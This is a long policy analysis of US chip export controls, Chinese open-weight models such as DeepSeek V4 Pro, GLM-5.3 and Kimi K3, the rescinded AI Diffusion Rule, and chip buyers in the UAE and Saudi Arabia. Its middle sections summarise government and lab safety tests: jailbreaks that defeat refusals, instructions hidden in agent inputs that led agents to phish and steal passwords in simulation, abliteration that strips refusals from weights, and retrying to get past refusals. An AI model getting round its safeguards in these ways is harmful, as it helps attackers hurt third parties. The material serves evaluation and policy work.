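A stricter rule in 2022 might not have stopped DeepSeek, because High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An A100 does at most 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16 bits. At 30 percent of that speed, the whole cluster could do the computation used to train V3 in about 41 days. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the A100's smaller memory and the links between the chips. The A100s were also American exports, so exported chips did help create a new developer near the frontier, but many of them were exported before any rule restricted them.

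### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's estimate that V3 cost $5.576 million to train leaves out part of the cost of developing the model, though many people took it as proof that chips no longer mattered much. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total covers the main training stage, a shorter stage that taught the model to handle long texts, and 5,000 hours of final training. DeepSeek itself pointed out that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, the price of buying a cluster, and the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

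Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds. He was relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the number. The chips supposedly included some 10,000 H100s, which the company could only have obtained through smugglers or a front company abroad. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip hours a year, and the final V3 run would have used less than 1 percent of those hours. Most of the rest would have gone to experiments, other models and serving customers.

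A newcomer with $6 million and 2,048 chips could not have produced V3 in 2024 without already knowing which experiments would work. Because DeepSeek published many of those findings, a newcomer in 2026 would have an easier time.

Amodei saw V3 as an ordinary point on a falling cost curve. He thought the cost of a given quality of model was dropping about fourfold a year, and V3 matched American models that were then six months to a year old. He also said that export controls were never likely to keep a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but that they can prevent it from buying a million, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to hide. This is a sensible defence of the controls as a way to preserve a national lead, but it is much less reassuring about misuse, because a model that needs only tens of thousands of chips may still be dangerous.

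### Whether chips hold Chinese developers back

Chinese developers have mostly said that limited access to chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In December 2025 DeepSeek's researchers said their V3.2 model had gaps in its general knowledge because it was trained with less compute than the leading closed models. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

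These people have an incentive to complain of a chip shortage, since it excuses a weaker product and may persuade someone to sell them more chips. But the size of their models supports their complaint. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs up to October 2026 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is the same as the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022.

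Despite the chip shortage, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing company Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that China would have an equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, before the end of the year (ChinaTalk, *China's Mythos Moment*). He could be right even if the shortage keeps Chinese companies behind the leaders for good, because they could still reach each of the leaders' levels of capability a few months late.

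At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 10,000 such chips do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 67 days. The premise that chips are a bottleneck therefore holds only weakly for the big Chinese companies. Chips limit how many training attempts these companies can make and how many customers they can serve, but the companies have enough chips to train the kind of model that worries security officials.

### The models of 2026

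Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It has 744 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Its predecessor, GLM-5, was the same size, used 40 billion parameters for each token and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about twice as much as V3. If GLM-5.2 kept that design, it probably used a similar amount, plus any later training.

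The Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. The model has more than two trillion parameters, as do the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within two weeks of the launch, and TechInformed describes K3 as open-weight. Alibaba publishes some of its models but not others. DeepSeek released V4 Pro with open weights in the spring.

Less is known about the chips. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, on H800s, as DeepSeek did with V3. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025, so American firms cannot sell it controlled chips without a licence. Chinese-made, smuggled and rented chips may all have been used to train the newer models, but outsiders cannot determine the proportions.

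Testers usually express a model's distance from the frontier in months, by finding the older closed model with similar scores and comparing release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's note for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives an estimate for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an American government estimate for the same model.

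| Model | What the tests covered | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including cyber | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | just under 7 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | about 4 | The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Barry |

The British institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up. Developers' own figures show a smaller gap. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on DeepSeek's tests, but CAISI found that it did worse on tests DeepSeek had not chosen, including some that were never published.

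GLM-5.3 is the most interesting of these models for the compute premise. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said it kept GLM-5.2's base model and got its gains from later training. In part of that training, the model practised finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of 100 difficult tasks on which GLM-5.2 had failed every time. A serious hacking ability can therefore appear within two months without a new base model, which makes the size of the original training run a poor guide to what a model can do in a given field. Chips may still be necessary, because such practice can use a great deal of compute and nobody outside Z.ai knows how much it took here.

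### Tests of their safeguards

In the same early-2025 interview, Amodei gave one of the first public accounts of a safety test on a DeepSeek model. Anthropic checks whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. He did not think the models of that time were literally dangerous in this way, but said later ones might be. Amodei runs a competitor and gave no numbers, so his account alone is weak evidence.

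CAISI published a fuller comparison in September 2025, putting three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 sets of tests. One part combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of the requests and the American models 8 percent. In another part, the testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read during a task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

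CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. But the gap is far too wide to be explained by how the results were presented.

Z.ai's models have done better on the easier tests. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests with a plainly criminal purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. They tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent. It was weaker on biology, answering sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

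The same model, GLM-5.2, never refused when the testers asked for the work without saying it was for a crime. They gave it ten tasks in which it had to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, with up to 300 messages per task, and recorded how far each model got before a refusal or a filter stopped it. Professional security testers make the same request every day, so training a model to refuse it would annoy many honest users. American companies deal with this partly through separate filters and checks on who the user is, neither of which works on a downloaded copy.

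The British and American institutes found much the same in their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work in their tests. One test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines, on which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten tries. The network had no defenders or alarms, so this is evidence about small and badly protected companies rather than banks. In the British institute's own tests of open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

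Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their protections on. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted defenders that spring (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the security firm Irregular ran its own tests in October, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model.

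All of these tests probably understate the problem because they use the model as its maker released it, so CAISI treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model. Someone who has the weights can use a method called abliteration to find and remove the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work. The method would also work on American open-weight models.

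The safeguards premise is therefore true for these companies. Their decision to publish the weights matters more to a determined attacker than any weakness in the models' refusals.

### Delays, promises and Beijing's plans

Chinese developers have paid some attention to the issue. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. With GLM-5.3, Zhipu partly acted on this promise before publishing the model's weights. According to KrASIA, it delayed the public release by about two weeks for more security checks and limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. Baptista and Chen reported at the time that it also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

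Two weeks is too short for defenders to prepare, and the new monitoring covers only Z.ai's own service. Z.ai reasonably argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software also need strong tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not decide who gets them. Anthropic itself says that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how seriously such companies take the risk. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their safety tests and have no policies to protect whistleblowers. Z.ai used to publish a list of the vulnerabilities GLM-5.3 had found, but it took the list down and said that future findings would go through state databases. Chinese law governs how companies disclose such flaws, so Z.ai may not have made this change by choice.

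Beijing may restrict these models more than their makers do. In June and July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, said the rules might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed graduated controls, ranging from a simple filing for basic open tools to a ban on publishing the most sensitive models.

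A draft rule followed on 16 October. It would require companies to get a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that passed at least one of three thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. Four released Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold, but none was thought to have reached the compute threshold. A ministry spokesperson cited misuse as a reason, including attacks on critical infrastructure by "non-state actors or malicious entities" (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)).

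The draft is much less restrictive than it sounds. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. The ministry also promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. The draft seems to be meant at least as much to protect Chinese inventions as to prevent misuse. Still, a Chinese ban on publishing the most capable weights would do more against misuse than most American chip rules, because it would restrict the release directly.

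### Distillation as a second route

A company short of chips can also distil another company's model by collecting its answers to many questions and training on them. This is ordinary practice when the model's owner agrees, as when DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 to help train V3. American companies object when a competitor distils their models through their paid services, against the terms of use.

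In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was hiding where its requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

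DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, when the journal *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train the base model might have contained text written by those models. Outsiders have trouble determining whether a model was distilled from another. Amodei, who declined to endorse the early accusations against DeepSeek, told ChinaTalk that a distilled model tends to pick up the stylistic habits of the original, and he hoped somebody would develop a proper statistical test for this.

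A rough calculation helps with the question of how much distillation can explain. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens. Together they would make 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Training a model of V3's size on them takes

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^10 ≈ 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

which 2,000 H100s could do in about six hours, on the earlier assumption of 40 percent efficiency. But the student must already be a capable model before it can make use of the lessons, and in V3's case getting that far took almost 200 times as much compute. The student's owner also needs chips to try out different mixtures of data and to serve the finished model. Anthropic argued on these grounds that distillation strengthens the case for export controls.

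The amount of text may be a poor measure of its value, since a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples of careful reasoning can improve a model a lot. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look too few to explain much of its ability, unless it had other accounts that Anthropic missed. It is less clear whether MiniMax and Moonshot had too few exchanges to explain much of theirs.

Distillation probably works less well for hacking than for general skills, because the American services block much of the material that a distilled model would learn from. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the test of Chrome attacks, where the leading American models averaged 76 percent, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason for the gap. GLM-5.3, which was trained directly on cyber tasks, did much better on the same kind of problem a month later. If that explanation is right, the blocks slow the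 spread of dangerous skills even to companies that copy everything else, and a company that wants those skills has to use its own compute to train for them.

The need for a strong base model is much less of a barrier once somebody has published one. A group that downloads V3 or GLM-5.2 gets a model that took several trillion trillion operations to train, without paying for that training. It can then improve the model through distillation or its own reinforcement learning, on a cluster far too small to trigger any export rule.

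## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: limits on chips for most countries

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation that would have capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Earlier chip rules had targeted China and a few dozen other countries, but this one required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with listed exceptions. It was partly an attempt to prevent the misuse of AI by controlling chip exports worldwide.

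### The stated reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, explained its reasons in the official text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It cited American intelligence agencies' view that AI models could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction" and "support powerful offensive cyber operations". One of its examples was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives laboratory protocols to an amateur and helps when an experiment fails. The bureau hoped that controlling large shipments of chips would keep advanced models from "malicious state and non-state actors".

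The Biden administration also wanted to gain time. If the largest clusters and the best models spread in stages, developers and governments could study the risks of each generation and prepare safeguards before the next one arrived. This is much the same idea as Toner's adaptation buffer.

But the bureau also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries in third countries, and to keep the United States ahead in AI. In *Silent Saboteurs*, the research firm Rhodium Group inferred three aims from the rule's design: to concentrate the largest training runs in the United States and trusted countries, to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative, and to shut China out. Keeping AI from terrorists or criminals is not on the list. That seems a fair reading, since the rule's mechanism has far more to do with where chips end up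 than with how they are used.

### How the rule worked

The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying chips almost freely. About two dozen countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, remained barred from buying them. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* puts the number of countries in between at about 150. This middle group included Poland, Switzerland, India, Saudi Arabia and Yemen.

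Each country in the middle group, whatever its size, could receive chips with a combined 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached this cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips could get up to twice as many, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

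A buyer in the middle group could also import up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a licence. These chips did not count towards the country's cap. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to pass the certificate on to the bureau.

Companies that wanted larger data centres could apply for approval as "validated end users". A company from the top group needed only one approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power within the top group, and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company from the middle group could get a narrower approval, which allowed it the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in each country at the end of 2025,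 rising to 320,000 in 2027.

The rule also included an export control on model weights, the first according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, including foreign models trained on chips subject to American rules. Companies from the top group could keep such weights in most countries if they met security conditions. The bureau would deny most other exports by default. The rule put no new restrictions on customers abroad using the models over the internet.

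### Which quantities of chips were safe

The bureau described the yearly exemption as "well below" the amount needed to train the most advanced models. It intended the country caps to allow training of any model short of the frontier. Approved operators' allowances were supposed to trail the largest clusters by about 12 months, or one generation. The table shows a test of these limits, again assuming that an H100 trains at 40 percent of its maximum speed.

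| Who has the chips | H100s | Compute of DeepSeek-V3 | Compute of GPT-4 | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, one year's exemption | 1,700 | 8 weeks | 11 months | 4.7 years |
| A whole country at its cap | 50,000 | 2 days | 12 days | 8 weeks |
| Approved operator, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 1 day | 6 days | 4 weeks |
| Approved operator, 2027 | 320,000 | 7 hours | 2 days | 9 days |

The bureau was right that the yearly exemption of 1,700 chips was too small for training a frontier model. But DeepSeek had just trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, only a fifth more. DeepSeek could not use the exemption because it is Chinese, whereas a company in Brazil or Poland with equally good engineers could have bought 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January without a licence.

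The exemption also did not limit the number of buyers in a country. Thirty companies could together import 51,000 H100s a year, more than the country's entire cap. Anthropic, which supported the rule, thought smugglers might exploit this by repeatedly making purchases just under the threshold, each worth roughly $40 million. It asked for a lower threshold, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*.

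The country cap was higher than its purpose suggests. If one company held all 50,000 chips, it could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in eight weeks, and the bureau's experts expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous activities significantly easier. In practice, many buyers would share the cap, and most would use their chips to serve customers. The bureau would also learn from the licences who was assembling a large cluster. But the cap applied to each country separately, so it did not limit the total number of chips across the roughly 150 countries it covered.

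*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the caps would become much tighter as chips improved. It calculates that a country's cap of 50,000 H100s was equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, but those 13,000 chips can do roughly the same total amount of computation. A fixed cap does leave a country further behind the frontier each year, but for an actor who only wants to reach a certain level of danger, the same cap gets looser as algorithms improve.

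For example, 1,700 H100s do about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, about a nineteenth of 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a buyer with only those chips can match the 10^26 FLOP models of early 2025 after 2.7 years, or after 1.3 years if it falls tenfold a year. A buyer who used the exemption again each year would match them sooner.

The 12-month lag for approved operators would also have produced a shorter delay in capability. Suppose frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and the operator always has the chips that the leaders had a year earlier. It then has a fifth of their compute but can use the latest algorithms, which reduce the compute needed by a factor g each year. The delay in years is

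delay = ln 5 / ln(5g)

The lag is seven months with g = 3 and five months with g = 10. An operator with worse algorithms would take longer. The allowances were also due to grow only 2.7-fold during 2026 and by about a fifth after that, so the lag would probably have increased. Still, a half-year delay is close to the gap that testers later measured between open Chinese models and the frontier.

### The line at 10^26 and the exemption for open weights

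The bureau wrote that smaller models had already shown worrying abilities, but that controlling their weights would be useless because copies were stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. The 10^26 line marked the point above which a control might still work.

In January 2025 few developers could afford a training run above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Lennart Heim, one of the researchers behind the compute-efficiency model, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that such a run would cost more than $100 million in compute and that nobody had published a model of that size. Consistent with his cost estimate, an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need 69 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour.

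The compute threshold looked badly out of date within two years. GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, although its original training had probably used less than a tenth of the threshold. The bureau had acknowledged that compute was a proxy for ability and that better measures might appear. China's draft export rule of 2026 combines the same threshold with other tests.

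The decision to leave out open weights matters more. The bureau explained that it knew of no open model above the threshold and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies had built good translation tools on open models, which independent researchers also used to study safety and defend against cyberattacks. The bureau promised to keep watching the risks.

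The rule then exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best open one. This was logical, since a thief has no reason to steal weights when better ones are free to download. But it meant that whoever published the most capable open model would set the level below which the control no longer applied. If a company anywhere released an open model able to help with a biological attack, the rule would stop protecting less capable closed models.

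The exemption could encourage publication. A Swiss company that trained a large model on American chips would need a licence to send the weights to most countries if it kept them secret, but not if it published them. CSIS called this an escape hatch and expected countries in the middle group to turn to open models partly for this reason. That might be good for competition, but an incentive to publish is odd in a rule meant to keep dangerous models from malicious actors.

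The bureau also allowed up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training on a published model, or 25 percent of the controlled amount if that was higher, before the control could apply. It called this a relatively small amount, although 2 × 10^25 FLOP is the estimated compute for all of GPT-4's training. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability through later training on an existing base model, so the allowance could well cover the training that makes a model dangerous.

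The caps might still have reduced the number of dangerous open models if they had applied to the developers most likely to publish them, but they depended on the buyer's country. Meta in the United States and Mistral in France had both published model weights, and neither faced a cap on chips at home. A Polish laboratory faced a cap even if it planned to keep its model behind careful filters. The rule's conditions for storing weights covered theft and smuggling but not publication.

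### Objections to the rule

Nvidia attacked the rule in a statement the day it came out, arguing that the restrictions "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would cover technology already found in gaming computers. The second complaint is weak, because the rule let chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres go to most countries without a licence. Nvidia had an obvious interest in opposing the rule, since it earned more abroad than at home (Fortune, 2025). Its spokesman also said that the country cap would push buyers towards other suppliers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*, but CSIS thought that Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term.

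DeepSeek released R1 a week after the rule, which strengthened the case against the rule. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) argued that the rule relied on an American lead large enough to hold China back, and that DeepSeek had put this lead in doubt. Oracle was planning billions of dollars of data centres in Malaysia, where CSIS expected the company to exceed the 7 percent limit. Rhodium, however, argued that efficient methods do not make large clusters less useful, because the leaders adopt the same methods and then train bigger models.

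For misuse, Rhodium's more important observation is that anyone could download R1, along with detailed information about how DeepSeek had trained it. The United States could limit the number of chips in Warsaw, but a user there could still run a Chinese reasoning model on a single server.

Governments in the middle group had a different complaint. Poland and the Baltic states belonged to NATO and firmly supported American security policy, yet the rule put them below Ireland, which is not in NATO. CSIS suggested that Washington doubted the lower-ranked countries' ability to enforce export controls. Rhodium pointed out that the rule divided the European Union's single market. China's foreign ministry said the United States was trying to deprive developing countries of technological progress.

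Supporters replied that the limits would change little, since more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters was in the top group. CSIS disagreed, noting that Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026 and arguing that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. CSIS feared that capped countries would gradually build their own systems outside American control. That would also make misuse harder to prevent, because Washington would have less influence over how those countries guard their chips and models.

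### The charge that chip limits concentrate power

The most serious objection was that the rule would leave one country and a handful of companies in charge of the most capable AI. The rule's percentage limits would have preserved the existing distribution of computing power for years, even if demand grew faster elsewhere. The big American cloud companies already had the lawyers, security staff and monitoring systems that approval required. CSIS thought companies from the middle group would find approval harder to get. These companies also had to show that they were reducing their dependence on Chinese suppliers.

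Rhodium expected that other governments might bring competition cases if the approvals seemed to favour American companies. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had a business interest in controls that held back cheaper rivals. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) backed the rule on grounds of national security and economic prosperity. Anthropic may have been motivated both by these concerns and by its business interest.

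Some politicians saw a benefit in concentrating frontier training computers in the United States. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, later asked the Trump administration to keep incentives for companies to hold most of these computers in the country under any replacement rule. They argued on industrial policy grounds, saying they wanted AI "built at home by American workers".

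Concentrating AI development among fewer developers may reduce misuse, because it lowers the chance that one of them is careless and leaves fewer sites to inspect. People in the middle group could still use the best models over the internet and train smaller models for their own languages and industries on 1,700 chips a year.

But access over the internet depends on the goodwill of a foreign company and its government. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about relying on a few widely used models also applies here. The rule also assumed that the United States and its closest allies would not misuse advanced AI themselves. A government with most of the world's computing power could use it for surveillance or cyberattacks, and other countries would be less able to defend themselves.

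The concentration objection is strongest against limits based on nationality. A laboratory in Switzerland could not earn the same access as one in Belgium by testing its models more carefully or promising not to publish their weights. Belfield's proposal would at least let any state obtain advanced chips by meeting safety standards for large training runs. Whoever sets the standards would still have a lot of power, but a country could get the restriction lifted by addressing the risk that justified it.

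### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it in the meantime. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports the bureau's complaints that the rule required heavy paperwork, "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with countries given "second-tier" status. These complaints are reasonable, but they do not address the bureau's earlier claim that wide sales could help people make weapons. The older restrictions on China and most of the Middle East stayed in force, as *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (Mondaq, 2025) explains.

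Finding a replacement took 18 months. A draft from early 2026 would have sorted exports by cluster size, with quick approval for up to 1,000 GB300 chips and talks between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more. Foreign owners of the largest clusters would also have had to invest in American data centres. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

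The bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as part of a new rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. In the new rule, the bureau wrote that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rescission also removed the licence requirement for unpublished weights. Companies had never had to comply with that requirement, so nobody knows whether it would have made theft or careless transfers less likely. By then several American models were far more capable than those the bureau had worried about in January 2025, and no specific export control on closed weights had replaced the requirement.

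## Buyers outside China: do new chip owners become model developers?

After the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule's country caps, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could buy far more chips than the rule would have allowed. South Korea and India are also buying many. These countries are a test of the claim that mass exports create new developers of dangerous models. So far the claim looks weak, because much of the hardware serves American companies and the best-documented local models are far behind the frontier. But the largest shipments began only around the end of 2025, and a country may need years to turn chips into a strong model.

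### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 leads the consortium building it, which includes American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a CNAS report, puts the accompanying deal at 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Reuters reported at the time that G42 would get about a fifth of these and American companies the rest. G42 is also building the campus's first large data centre, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

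Actual approvals have been much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company's limit is 7 percent of the yearly figure in the Emirati deal. Still, at CSIS's conversion rate, 35,000 GB300s equal about 135,000 H100s, nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, they could do 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

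In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first chips for the campus had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By October the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. Humain's latest order is for about 27,000 chips using 84 megawatts. At the same power per chip, 200 megawatts would power about 64,000 chips.

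Besides G42, Abu Dhabi has another buyer, Aleria, which is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips for "sovereign AI", according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). That is nearly eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, although Aleria's expansion includes a data centre in the United States.

The UAE was training large models well before these deals. In September 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published the weights of Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used 15 months later, though V3 was a far better model. The institute rented up to 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud, so it did not need to import any chips.

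In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that did well on mathematics with only 32 billion parameters. They built it on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, so a Chinese company had done most of the training computation for the UAE's best-known reasoning model. The university has since trained its own base model, K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

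### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, founded Humain in May 2025. The oil company Saudi Aramco bought 49 percent of it in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain's chief executive announced its first shipment of new Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. The company had said it would need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. The 35,000 approved so far are less than a tenth of that number.

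Humain acts more as a supplier of computing power than as a model developer. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) describes its 84-megawatt programme with Nvidia, which begins with about 6,000 chips for Humain's own cloud service. About 21,000 newer chips follow from mid-2027, but 50 of the 70 megawatts they will use are for an unnamed American client. That leaves roughly 12,000 of the 27,000 chips for Humain Cloud, whose customers include Saudi ministries and companies. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has provisionally taken half of the first 100 megawatts at another site. Amazon is to run up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh, and Elon Musk's xAI plans a 500-megawatt centre with Humain. Adobe and the video company Luma AI are also customers.

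Humain has a financial reason to rent out its chips rather than train its own models, since a training run brings in no rent. It wants to depend less on its shareholders' money, and EnterpriseAM reports that it plans to sign up customers first and use their contracts to attract lenders. But even 12,000 chips no faster than H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about eight days, so Humain will have the hardware for such a run if its owners want one.

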